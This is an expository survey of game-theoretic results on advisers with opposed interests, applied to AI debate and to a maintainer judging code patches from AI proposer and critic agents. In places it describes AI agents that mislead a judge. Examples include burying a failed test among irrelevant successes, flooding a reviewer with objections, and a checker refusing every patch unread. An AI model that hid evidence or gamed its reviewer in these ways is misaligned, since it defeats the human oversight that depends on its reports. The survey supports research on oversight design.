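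The test for self-serving challenges has a similar weakness, since in equilibrium the second adviser always agrees and the judge never applies it. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* keeps only equilibria that hold up under a broad class of beliefs about the advisers' errors. In these equilibria, advisers reveal only intervals, as a single adviser does. The analysis still favours consulting advisers with small and opposite biases, even though they do not reveal everything.

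### Advisers who only want to win

Krishna and Morgan find that if both advisers are extremists, the judge learns nothing from either one or from both together. This matters for AI debate because the systems in the game Irving and colleagues proposed try only to win, so a proposer wants the judge to accept every patch and a critic wants every patch rejected.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that costless messages from a single adviser carry no information if the adviser always wants the other party to cooperate, whatever the adviser knows. Extra rounds of conversation do not help.

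Adding an opponent does not help either if the judge has only the advisers' words to go on. Suppose that in some equilibrium the judge accepted 80% of sound patches and 30% of faulty ones. Now suppose the proposer argues as it does for a sound patch, while the critic argues as it does for a faulty one. If the patch is faulty, only the proposer has changed its behaviour. It can't gain from the change, so the judge accepts at most 30% of the time. If the patch is sound, only the critic has changed its behaviour. It can't gain either, so the judge accepts at least 80% of the time. But the judge hears the same exchange in both cases, so the acceptance rate must be the same. To avoid this contradiction, the judge must accept sound and faulty patches equally often.

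The argument holds for an exchange of any length and for any rule the judge might follow, including one fixed in advance. In Battaglini's setting, by contrast, a judge could get the truth much more easily by committing to a decision that is bad for everyone whenever the advisers disagree. This doesn't work with a strictly opposed pair, because no decision is bad for both advisers. For example, if the judge refused every disputed patch, the critic could win by disputing everything.

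The result assumes that both advisers know whether the patch is sound and have learned to argue as well as possible for either side. Models that are still poor liars may reveal more about whether it is sound. The most direct remedy is to let the judge check something. If the maintainer can run the function on an empty list, the same exchange has a different effect depending on whether the patch is sound. Penalties for lying also create this difference.

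Another remedy is to give the advisers some stake in the right decision. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems. Each system prefers better treatments, but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company has a system in the market, these biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' goals is the doctor's own.

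More generally, Collina and colleagues require that some weighted sum of the advisers' utilities, using nonnegative weights, be close to the user's utility. When this condition holds and a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best decision, the user does about as well in every equilibrium with the misaligned advisers. Advisers rewarded only for winning don't meet the condition. The proposer's utility depends only on whether the patch is accepted and the critic's only on whether it is rejected, so no weighted sum of the two depends on whether the patch is sound.

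Collina and colleagues tested the premise by producing up to 100 AI personas from reworded versions of one prompt and having them judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination of personas matched the target judgements substantially better than any single persona did. This is evidence that meeting the condition may be easier than aligning one model. The experiment didn't test whether a judge can get this benefit by talking with the models.

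The theorem also differs from cheap talk in assuming that each provider commits to a rule for how its system will converse, for example by fixing a model's weights, and that the user knows all the rules before choosing how to respond. Real users rarely know how a model would behave in every conversation.

Commitment can lead advisers to reveal the truth even when they have no common interest. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies opposed senders who choose experiments for the judge to see, instead of merely making claims. A critic, for instance, might have to choose a set of tests before seeing the results and then publish every result. With two possible states, such as a sound patch and a faulty one, every equilibrium reveals the truth as long as at least one sender has more than a trivial interest in what the judge learns. The advisers' interests are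 as opposed as in the win-only debate, but they can no longer say whatever suits them after learning the answer.

An adviser whose preferences do not depend on the truth can sometimes be informative if the judge has more than two options. For example, a salesperson who earns the same commission on two products has no reason to misreport which one suits the customer. But this honesty requires the adviser to be exactly indifferent. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that some equilibria of this kind disappear once the adviser's preferences depend even slightly on the truth.

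### Decisions with several parts

Large biases do less damage when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the maintainer must decide how long to test a patch and how many users should receive it first. One adviser wants less testing than the maintainer does and the other wants more users, but neither is biased on the other question. In Battaglini's solution, the maintainer believes each adviser only on the question on which that adviser is unbiased. The second adviser's report then settles the length of testing, so the first can affect only the number of users, where it has no reason to mislead the maintainer.

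The biases don't have to line up with the parts of the decision. With quadratic losses, the judge can ask each adviser about the direction at right angles to its bias. If the two biases point along different lines, the two answers identify the state exactly. This works however large the biases are. It also works despite occasional errors, because any pair of answers describes a possible state, so the judge never has to explain a contradiction. In the quadratic case, the advisers also can't gain by colluding.

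Battaglini's motivating example is the 1977 US House debate on the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules presented evidence about health and the environment, while opponents argued almost entirely about economic effects such as unemployment in the car industry. Both sides were strongly biased, but together they conveyed a lot of information.

Battaglini's construction relies on the advisers having different interests, but it fails if their biases point in exactly opposite directions, because the judge would then ask both about the same thing and neither about the matter in dispute. A proposer and critic with constant-sum rewards have biases opposed in this way.

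Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, found a further limit. They imagine a policymaker dividing a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military. Under Battaglini's scheme, the policymaker asks the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military. But if the right-wing analyst says that education needs 50% of the budget and the left-wing analyst says that the military needs 70%, the total exceeds the budget. The analysts' honesty depends on how the policymaker responds to such incompatible reports.

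Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when biases are very large, full revelation requires a possible state that is the least attractive choice for both advisers. The judge can then punish contradictory reports by choosing it. In the budget example, that choice could be giving everything to healthcare. Exactly opposite biases allow no such punishment, because what is worst for one adviser is best for the other. The shape of the set of possible states also matters. If it is a disc of radius 1 and the biases point in different directions, full revelation is possible only if neither bias is longer than 1.

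These punishments again rely on strange beliefs, because the policymaker would have to respond to a disagreement about education and the military by concluding that neither needs any money. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also look for equilibria in which small errors by the advisers cause only small errors in the decision. If the range is two-dimensional and has a smooth boundary, even small biases prevent any of these equilibria from being fully revealing, unless the biases point in the same direction. But under mild conditions, some information gets through however large the biases are, as long as they are not exactly opposite.

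Ambrus and Takahashi leave open whether any informative equilibrium passes this test when the advisers' biases are exactly opposite. They show that as such biases grow without limit, the judge's decisions come to vary only in directions perpendicular to the dispute, so the advisers may still inform the judge about matters on which they don't disagree. Rebuttal restores full revelation when biases are mild, but further rounds of talk do not restore it when biases are large.

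Errors in what the advisers observe cause another problem. According to *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), Battaglini later showed that if every expert's observations contain independent noise, full revelation is impossible however many experts or dimensions there are. The judge would like to average several experts' views on the same matter, but can trust each expert only on some matters.

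### Knowing the advisers' biases

All these schemes require the judge to know how the advisers are biased. Krishna and Morgan assume that everyone knows both biases exactly. Battaglini's advisers don't need to know each other's goals in full, but the judge must know the directions of both biases, and the advisers must know that the judge knows them.

A judge who is wrong about an adviser's bias can end up worse off than with no advice. Suppose the maintainer believes that a single adviser has a bias of 1/12 and so chooses 1/6 after "low" and 2/3 after "high". If the bias is really 1/2, the adviser says "high" in every state, so the maintainer always chooses 2/3 and loses 0.111 on average. Ignoring the adviser and choosing 1/2 would lose only 0.083.

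## Opposed advisers whose claims can be checked or are costly to fake

If two advisers only want to win and can make any claim without penalty, a judge learns nothing from them. The judge can learn much more if the advisers hold checkable evidence that they can withhold but not fake, such as a test that the maintainer can rerun. Even a single biased adviser may then reveal everything it knows, if the judge responds correctly to silence.

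### How scepticism forces disclosure

Suppose again that a maintainer must decide what share of users receive a patch on the first day. The best share θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent that wrote the patch always wants the largest possible share. The agent has a test log that proves what θ is, and it can show the log or say nothing.

If the maintainer treats silence as uninformative and chooses 1/2, an agent whose log proves a higher θ gains by showing it. Only agents with θ below 1/2 then stay silent, so their average θ is 1/4. Once the maintainer responds to silence by choosing 1/4, agents with θ between 1/4 and 1/2 also gain by showing their logs. The average θ among silent agents falls to 1/8, and so on. The process stops only when the maintainer assumes that a silent agent has the worst possible log and releases the patch to nobody. Every agent with a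 better log then shows it, and the maintainer learns θ. Economists call this "unravelling".

For this to work, the maintainer must know that the agent has a log and could show it at no cost. The maintainer must also know which way the agent is biased, since an agent that wanted a small release would stay silent about a high θ instead of a low one. Finally, the maintainer must know what evidence to expect. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. A buyer who doesn't know what else matters in a furnace can't tell what the salesman has left out.

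*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) studies a related problem in which the judge can check each of an expert's arguments but doesn't know how many arguments exist. A biased expert then exaggerates the case for its side but does not hide everything unfavourable.

### What an opponent adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge knows which facts matter, knows what the parties want and reasons well about their strategies. If the judge lacks this knowledge or skill, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less knowledge and skill.

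*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the central result, which is that full revelation is the only equilibrium if every possible state has an adviser who wants the judge to know it. A proposer and a critic nearly meet this condition. When the maintainer is about to merge a faulty patch, the critic gains by showing an input on which it fails, and when the maintainer is about to reject a sound one, the proposer gains by showing that it works. The maintainer does not have to think of testing an edge case such as an empty list, or even know which adviser wants the patch merged.

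This argument needs much less from the judge than unravelling does, but it still assumes that each adviser has the evidence for its side.

### When an adviser may have nothing to show

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) considers an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can check what the two parties submit but not how much they know. A silent party may be hiding bad evidence or may have no evidence at all, so the unravelling argument no longer holds. In the equilibria Shin describes, the arbitrator's rule depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

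To see why, suppose that 80% of patches are sound, and that the proposer of a sound patch can prove it half the time. When a patch is faulty, a critic can sometimes prove it. The table shows how likely a patch is to be faulty if nobody presents proof.

| Advisers, all silent | Share of faults the critic can prove | Chance that the patch is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer alone | – | 33% |
| Proposer and critic | 50% | 20% |
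| Proposer and critic | 90% | 5% |
| Proposer and critic | 99% | 0.5% |

Suppose the maintainer refuses any patch with more than a 1% chance of being faulty. Without a critic, the maintainer must reject every unproven patch, including half of the sound ones. With a critic that can prove 99% of faults, the maintainer can merge a patch when both advisers are silent. The maintainer then rejects no sound patches and accepts only 1% of the faulty ones. The silence of a good enough critic can therefore spare a cautious judge many false rejections.

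But the maintainer must know how good the critic is. If it can really prove only 90% of faults, about 5% of the patches merged after silence will be faulty. The proposer's abilities matter too. If it could prove 95% of sound patches instead of half, then with the same critic, the chance that a patch is faulty when both sides are silent would rise from about 5% to 33%.

An adviser may also lack evidence because it chose not to look. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who learns in secret and has a limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered, which may be very little if the sender had no reason to look further.

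### Two advisers on the same side

Opposed advisers are not always the best pair for a judge who knows how to interpret silence. In *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) study experts who each have some chance of learning the best decision but want a particular decision regardless of the truth. An informed expert can pretend to know nothing but cannot misreport. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee found that the judge may do best when the experts have identical, extreme preferences.

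In the release decision, suppose each adviser independently has a 50% chance of obtaining a log that proves θ. One kind of adviser always wants the largest possible release and another always wants the smallest. The maintainer's loss is again the squared distance from θ. The table compares a sceptical maintainer, who considers the advisers' reasons for staying silent, with one who always chooses 1/2 after silence.

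| Advisers | Average loss, sceptical maintainer | Average loss, maintainer who always chooses 1/2 after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One who wants a large release | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Two with opposite aims | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Two who want a large release | 0.037 | 0.052 |

With opposed advisers, only one will reveal a given θ, and half the time that adviser has no log. If both advisers want a large release, either will reveal a high θ, so the maintainer misses a high θ only a quarter of the time. Neither will reveal a low θ, but the sceptical maintainer allows for this by choosing 1/3 after silence. A maintainer who instead chooses 1/2 after silence makes large errors when θ is low, and is better off with the opposed pair. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's finding that opposition helps most when the judge is unsophisticated.

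Two advisers on the same side can also be better than two opposed ones when the decision is whether to accept or reject. If 80% of patches are sound, wrongly accepting a patch is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, and each adviser can prove its case half of the time, the maintainer decides correctly 90% of the time with a proposer and a critic, and 95% of the time with two critics. The 95% figure assumes that the critics find faults independently, since a second critic that misses the same faults as the first adds nothing.

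### Advisers who choose what to test

In the models above, advisers decide whether to show evidence they already have. Gentzkow and Kamenica study advisers who choose which tests to run before anyone knows the results, which everyone then sees. In their model, competition can leave the judge with less information than collusion would.

In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug seems better. The other half buy the one that seems better only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company can either reveal for whom its drug works well or reveal nothing. The table shows the share of all customers who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

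| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 reveals nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If neither company reveals anything, the demanding customers buy nothing and the others split evenly. If only company 2 reveals, it wins the 20% of customers for whom its drug works well, including the demanding ones. But the other 80% learn that its drug won't work well for them, so those among them who always buy something choose company 1. Each company therefore sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise total sales, both would reveal, and they would together sell to 68% of customers instead of 50%.

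If each company can also test its rival's drug, each gains by exposing the rival, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call "Blackwell-connected". Whatever the others reveal, each adviser must be able to produce alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. When the condition holds and advisers choose their tests without randomising, no equilibrium is less informative than the collusive outcome. If one were, at least one adviser would prefer the collusive outcome and could produce it alone. When the condition fails, there are always some preferences for which competition reduces information.

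For code review, this means the critic should have the same access as the proposer. If only the proposer can test the patch on customers' data, the critic can't expose a fault that appears only there. Equal access may not be enough if each side can do only a limited amount of testing. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two food companies can investigate whether genetically modified ingredients are safe, but neither can settle the question alone. The company that uses the ingredients investigates as much as it can. Its rival, which benefits from customers' doubts, doesn't investigate, although the two would investigate more if they colluded.

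Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no adviser can drown out the information others provide, for instance by sending many useless messages. The judge in their model processes everything without effort, so the worst an adviser can do is provide nothing. A maintainer with an hour to spare can't process everything, so a proposer could hide one failed test among thousands of irrelevant successes, and a critic could raise more objections than anyone has time to check. Adding an adviser could then leave the maintainer knowing less, even if everything the adviser submitted were true. Limits on length are therefore important for an opposed pair, and the game in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained their models included a length penalty.

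The order of moves also matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica's advisers act simultaneously, but debaters usually take turns. An adviser that takes turns may withhold something it wants the judge to know, because disclosing it could provoke a reply that reveals even more.

### Strictly opposed advisers who choose tests

Advisers with constant-sum rewards have no reason to collude, so we learn little about them by comparing competition with collusion. A more relevant result, from Ravindran and Cui, is that strictly opposed advisers reveal the truth when there are two possible states.

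Suppose a maintainer merges a patch when at least 90% sure that it is sound. At 95%, the patch is certain to be merged, but a decisive test would create a 5% chance of rejection, so the critic wants one. At 80%, the patch is certain to be rejected, so the proposer wants one. Whenever the maintainer is uncertain, one adviser would do better if the truth came out. Either adviser can choose a test that settles the question, so in equilibrium neither gets less than it would from full revelation. The proof shows that if the judge remained uncertain, at least one adviser could get more than it would from full revelation by choosing a different test.

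With more than two states, the judge may learn only what the decision requires. If the maintainer would reject a patch for either of two faults, neither adviser has a reason to establish which fault the patch has. Ravindran and Cui prove that when the judge has a finite number of options, the advisers almost always reveal enough for the judge to choose the best one. Every equilibrium reveals the exact state only if the judge prefers a different option in each state.

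The theorem assumes that advisers can choose from a wide range of tests. If the range is very limited, zero-sum competition can reduce what the judge learns. A single type of test can be enough if advisers can repeat it as often as they like, as when companies choose the size of a clinical trial. Full revelation also follows, except in rare borderline cases, if advisers start with some private information but are still uncertain about the state. The result therefore doesn't cover a coding agent that already knows its patch is faulty.

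### When showing or hiding evidence is costly

Showing evidence can take effort, and hiding it can lead to punishment. In January 2015, for example, US road-safety regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that the effect of adding an adviser depends on whether advisers must make an effort to show evidence or are punished for hiding it.

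If showing evidence is costly, a judge can be worse off with more advisers. An adviser with moderately good news pays to show it because silence would make the judge too pessimistic. But if another adviser is likely to correct the judge anyway, the first can stay silent and save the expense. If hiding evidence is costly, more advisers can instead help the judge. An adviser pays to hide bad news to make the judge too optimistic, which is less worthwhile if another adviser is likely to correct the judge. A designer who wants advisers to encourage each other's honesty should therefore keep the cost of disclosing evidence low and the cost of hiding it high.

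### Lies that cost more the larger they are

Many claims are possible but costly to fake. For instance, the more an adviser exaggerates a benchmark result, the more work it may have to do to make the result look real, or the larger the penalty it may face if caught. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses two opposed advisers who both know the truth and can lie at a cost that grows with the size of the lie.

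Let θ now be the net value of merging a patch, so the maintainer should merge when θ is positive. The proposer gains θ + 1 from a merge and the critic gains θ − 1, so they disagree whenever θ is between −1 and 1. They each report a number simultaneously, and a lie of size *x* reduces the liar's payoff by *x*².

Unlike in cheap talk, the maintainer can't ignore both reports in equilibrium. If the maintainer did, lying would only hurt the advisers, so they would tell the truth and their reports would be worth reading. But the advisers can't always be honest either. If the maintainer trusted every report, a proposer whose patch had a value just below zero could get it merged by slightly overstating that value.

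In some equilibria the maintainer always decides correctly, but Vaccari rejects them as implausible. In one, if both advisers unexpectedly reported the same modest positive value, the maintainer would conclude that the patch was probably bad. Under two restrictions on how the maintainer interprets reports, essentially one equilibrium remains. When the advisers are mirror images, as here, the maintainer follows whichever report is more extreme. For example, if the proposer reports 0.6 and the critic −0.5, the maintainer merges.

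Both advisers tell the truth if θ is below about −0.39 or above 0.39. At θ = −0.5, for example, the proposer would have to report 0.5 to overturn an honest critic. That lie would reduce its payoff by 1, and a merge would add only 0.5. Closer to zero, both advisers sometimes lie. At θ = −0.2, the proposer tells the truth about 80% of the time. The critic does so only 20% of the time, even though the patch should be rejected, and otherwise exaggerates the harm to guard against a lie by the proposer. The maintainer wrongly merges the patch about 14% of the time.

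Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, compare this pair with a single adviser. The game with a lone proposer has many equilibria, so they use the same rule to select the outcome in both cases. Suppose θ follows a standard normal distribution. In the selected outcome, the lone proposer reports 0.39 for every θ between −0.39 and 0.39, and the maintainer merges all of these patches. Adding the critic prevents most of the bad merges, but the maintainer also rejects some good patches, including about 14% of those with θ = 0.2. The average loss from wrong decisions falls from about 0.029 to about 0.006.

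Sanesi and Vaccari prove that in this outcome the judge gains from adding an opposed adviser whenever the two advisers are mirror images, or whenever lying is costly enough for the added adviser, regardless of how costly it is for the original one. An honest critic limits how far the proposer can mislead the judge, but a critic that can lie at little cost adds errors of its own. Making the critic more biased does not reliably help.

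Decisions that are better for the judge can reduce total welfare if the advisers' interests count too. In one of Sanesi and Vaccari's examples, total welfare is about 0.2% higher with one adviser than with an opposed pair whose second member loses a lot by lying. This matters more for lobbying or lawsuits than for AI evaluators whose rewards exist only to motivate them.

An opposed pair can also do worse than a single neutral investigator. In Vaccari's model, the pair leaves some errors at any finite cost of lying, so a sufficiently reliable and precise investigation does better. Shin's argument for hearing both parties in arbitration, by contrast, assumed that neither could misrepresent the evidence. Vaccari does not calculate how good an investigation would have to be, and the comparison leaves out the cost of investigating.

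A sufficiently sceptical judge can do better with one adviser than with two. In the example above, suppose the maintainer hears only the proposer and merges only if the proposer reports at least 1. At θ = −0.1, reporting 1 would be a lie costing 1.21, more than the 0.9 the proposer would gain from a merge. At θ = 0.1, the lie would cost 0.81 and the gain would be 1.1, so the proposer tells it. The maintainer then merges every good patch and no bad ones, although proposers of modestly good patches have to exaggerate.

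Sanesi and Vaccari's selection rule excludes this outcome because it would require the maintainer to find a report of 1 convincing but reject one of 0.99. That objection does not apply if the maintainer can announce the threshold in advance and keep to it, but the maintainer must still know how biased the proposer is and how much its lies cost. If lies cost only a quarter as much as the maintainer thinks, the same threshold lets through every patch with a value above about −0.46. With two mirror-image advisers, the maintainer can follow the more extreme report without knowing the cost of lying, though a lower cost still leads to more mistakes.

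## Which design makes evaluators search harder

An evaluator usually has to search for evidence before it can show or hide any. Searching takes time and computing power, and a maintainer who reads "no faults found" can't tell whether the search was thorough. An evaluator's reward therefore affects how hard it searches as well as what it reports.

### Why a neutral investigator stops early

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two partisans can be easier to motivate than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the earlier model. The model assumes that nobody can observe effort and that pay can depend only on the final decision, because a decision is easier to verify than the evidence behind it.

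Suppose a patch already runs for a tenth of users, and the maintainer can widen the release, withdraw it or leave it alone. The patch has a 50% chance of having a hidden benefit, which would justify widening the release, and an independent 50% chance of having a hidden fault, which would justify withdrawing it. If it has both, they cancel out and the maintainer should leave the release alone. Searching for either one takes one unit of effort and finds it 80% of the time if it exists, so each search has a 40% chance of success.

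A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the maintainer changes the release, in either direction, will stop searching after finding a fault. The fault is enough to make the maintainer withdraw the patch, which earns the bonus. Finding a benefit too would cancel the fault, so the maintainer would leave the release unchanged and the investigator would earn no more than for finding nothing.

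Other bonuses don't solve the problem. Suppose the investigator looks for faults first. To keep it searching for a benefit after it has found a fault, "leave alone" must pay more than "withdraw". To keep it searching after it has found no fault, "widen" must pay more than "leave alone". But with those payments, finding a fault can only lower its pay, so it would never look for one.

The maintainer could motivate an investigator that had to commit to both searches before seeing any results, but it would be expensive. The investigator's chance of finding exactly one piece of evidence is 40% with one search and 48% with two. Since the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the bonus must be at least 12.5 to cover that search's cost. The maintainer would then pay 6 on average for searches that cost 2 in total.

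Two advocates are much cheaper. One earns a bonus only if the maintainer widens the release, and the other only if the maintainer withdraws it. Each earns its bonus when it finds evidence and its opponent does not, which happens 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.17 covers its search cost. The maintainer pays 2 in total on average, which equals the cost of the two searches.

Two advocates also lead to better decisions. Suppose the lone investigator searches for one kind of evidence and tries the other only if the first search fails. When a patch has both a fault and a benefit, this investigator almost always finds one and never reports both, so the maintainer wrongly changes the release for 24% of all patches. With two advocates, the maintainer makes this mistake for 8%.

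The argument depends on the restriction on pay. If the maintainer could pay 2.5 for each verified piece of evidence, a single investigator would be willing to search for both pieces, and the average payment would again be 2. A reviewer that must supply a failing test for each fault is close to this case. A reward based on a judge's verdict, as in debate training, is closer to Dewatripont and Tirole's case.

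Unlike these investigators, a conservative checker is inclined to refuse, which gives it another way to avoid effort. If its reward penalises only false acceptances, it does best by refusing every patch without reading it. It has a reason to search only if it also gains from approving sound patches.

### When advocates can hide what they find

In the version of the model that Beniers and colleagues use, agents can't conceal evidence. They note that when searching takes effort, agents look only for evidence they want to supply, so they would have nothing to conceal. But a single test can reveal either a benefit or a fault. A proposer that found a fault would keep quiet, and the maintainer would learn of it only if the critic found it too.

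Forbidding concealment can reduce searching, however. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) models a sender who wants to influence a decision maker's beliefs. Suppose the maintainer thinks a patch is 50% likely to be sound, and the proposer's reward is proportional to that confidence. A decisive test is equally likely to raise the maintainer's confidence to 100% or lower it to zero. The average is still 50%, so a proposer that must publish the result has no reason to run the test, even if it takes little effort.

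A proposer that may hide a bad result can gain from testing, so the maintainer expects a test and treats silence as a sign of failure. If the proposer ran no test, the maintainer would have zero confidence in the proposal, compared with an average of 50% if it did. The proposer therefore runs the test, and the maintainer learns the result. With less certain tests, some information stays hidden, but Xu and Suen find that greater freedom to conceal can still lead to more disclosure.

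Adding an opponent does not always increase effort. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) finds that if experts' rewards are proportional to the judge's beliefs, the more one expert searches, the less reason the other has to search, even if they want opposite things. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates instead earn a bonus for a particular decision. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) compares a judge who investigates with advocates who report to an uninformed judge, and finds that the advocates exert more effort.

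### The burden of proof

Partisans can have an advantage even when effort is not an issue. Shin compares two opposed parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. The adversarial procedure is strictly better in this model because the arbitrator can choose which party must prove its case.

In a simplified example, half of all disputed patches are faulty, and accepting a faulty patch is as bad as rejecting a sound one. The proposer has a 90% chance of proving whether a patch is sound, and the critic has a 50% chance. A neutral arbitrator has a 70% chance, the average of the two. In the other 30% of cases the arbitrator must guess and is wrong half the time, so 15% of all decisions are wrong.

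With two parties, each shows proof only if it helps its own side. Both are therefore silent on 10% of sound patches, because the proposer has no proof, and on 50% of faulty ones, because the critic has none. When both are silent, the patch is probably faulty, so the maintainer should reject it, which puts the burden of proof on the proposer. The only errors are rejections of sound patches that the proposer couldn't prove sound, which make up 5% of all decisions.

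In this example, the advantage comes entirely from the gap between the parties' chances of obtaining proof. If each had a 70% chance, silence would carry no information and the error rate would be 15%, the same as the neutral arbitrator's. Shin traces the result to increasing returns to a party's information. Raising the proposer's chance from 90% to 95% would halve the errors, but raising the critic's from 50% to 80% would not help, because the burden of proof would stay on the proposer.

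The arbitrator has to know which party is better informed. If the maintainer put the burden on the critic instead, merging every patch that the critic couldn't prove faulty, 25% of decisions would be wrong. Disclosure costs can also weaken the case for two parties. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) present their results as a qualification of Shin's argument, since these costs can do harm even when the added party is an opponent. With several parties, the judge can be worse off when disclosure costs fall or one party becomes more likely to be informed.

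### Two searches against one

A comparison with one investigator may favour two parties simply because they have the resources to make two searches. Shin's assumption about average information does not fully answer this objection. In the example, a neutral arbitrator who could make both parties' searches, with independent chances of success, would obtain proof 95% of the time. Only 2.5% of decisions would then be wrong, half as many as with the two parties.

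*Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) compares an investigator who makes two independent searches with two opposing parties who make one each. If each search has a 70% chance of success, an honest investigator produces proof in 91% of cases. The parties produce it in only 70%, because the party that the truth would hurt hides whatever it finds. The honest investigator is therefore the better choice if nobody can challenge the decision afterwards.

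The parties can still help monitor a biased judge. In Iossa and Palumbo's model, a party can pay to appeal, which starts a new search for evidence. Each party knows that its opponent will have hidden any evidence unfavourable to itself, so a party that loses without proof has good reason to think an appeal would uncover some. Letting the parties supply the evidence is most useful when the judge has wide discretion and might abuse it. A neutral investigator is more attractive when fixed rules limit that discretion.

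A neutral investigator can also use evidence that partisans discard. Kobayashi and Froeb model adversarial fact-finding as an estimate based on each side's most favourable piece of evidence, and neutral fact-finding as an average of the whole sample. Suppose an evaluator has ten measurements of how much a patch speeds up a program. The midpoint between the highest and lowest measurements is a better estimate than the average if the errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, but a worse one if they follow a bell curve.

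Allowing both designs the same number of searches makes the comparison fairer but leaves out motivation. A single investigator with the resources for two searches is better than two advocates only if it carries out both searches.

### Duplicated effort and inflated evidence

Opposed parties spend some of their money cancelling each other's efforts. Parisi models a lawsuit as a contest in which each side spends money to improve its chances. In the simplest such contest, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the case is worth 100 to each side, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, just as if each had spent a token amount. If the judge's own investigation determined half of the outcome, each would spend 12.5. More generally, Parisi finds that the parties spend less when the judge relies more on evidence the court has gathered or scrutinises their evidence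 more closely.

In Demougin and Deffains's model, from *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial one. But each party's wealth limits its investigation, so the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls all the spending.

Parties who must pay to testify may also choose sensibly when to do so. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) compares letting each party decide whether to testify with having an arbiter decide in advance how many parties to hear. Both parties already know the correct amount of damages, so the model covers the cost of presenting evidence but not the cost of finding it.

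Suppose the correct amount is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and testimony reveals it at a cost of 0.5. The plaintiff testifies if the amount is at least 0.5 above average, and the defendant testifies if it is at least 0.5 below. Otherwise both stay silent and the arbiter awards the average. The parties thus avoid the cost of testimony when it would make little difference, which an arbiter who must decide in advance can't do.

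The better procedure depends on how much accuracy matters. If an error of size *e* causes a loss of θ*e*², the adversarial procedure has the lower total loss when θ is between about 0.32 and 6.2. The arbiter does better by hearing nobody when θ is below that range, and by always hearing one party when θ is above it.

Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate at a cost. Any party that testifies exaggerates, but the arbiter corrects for this and learns the truth, so the money spent on exaggeration is wasted. If the arbiter orders both to testify, each exaggerates less because the arbiter gives each claim less weight. When exaggerating is expensive and testifying itself is cheap, an arbiter who requires both parties to testify does better than the adversarial procedure, however much accuracy matters. This arbiter still hears opposed parties but decides for them whether they testify.

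### Attacking the other side's evidence

An adviser can also win by casting doubt on its opponent's evidence instead of finding its own. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a trial in which a party may show one piece of evidence while hiding a second, decisive one. The opponent then asks questions to persuade the judge that evidence is missing. The questions sometimes expose a deceitful party, but they can also make an honest one look deceitful.

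Suppose the plaintiff has enough evidence to win in 100 cases and deserves to win in 80 of them. Without cross-examination, the judge makes 20 errors. The cross-examiner wants as many plaintiffs as possible to lose, so it asks questions that 15 of the undeserving plaintiffs and 15 of the deserving ones fail. A plaintiff who fails is as likely to deserve to lose as to win, which in the model is just enough for the judge to find for the defendant. The judge still makes 20 errors, but 15 of them now favour the defendant.

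Although the number of errors is the same, the parties have less reason to investigate. A plaintiff with evidence now wins 70 of the 100 cases instead of all of them, and the defendant can rely on cross-examination rather than look for evidence. Fluet and Lanzi find that this makes decisions less accurate.

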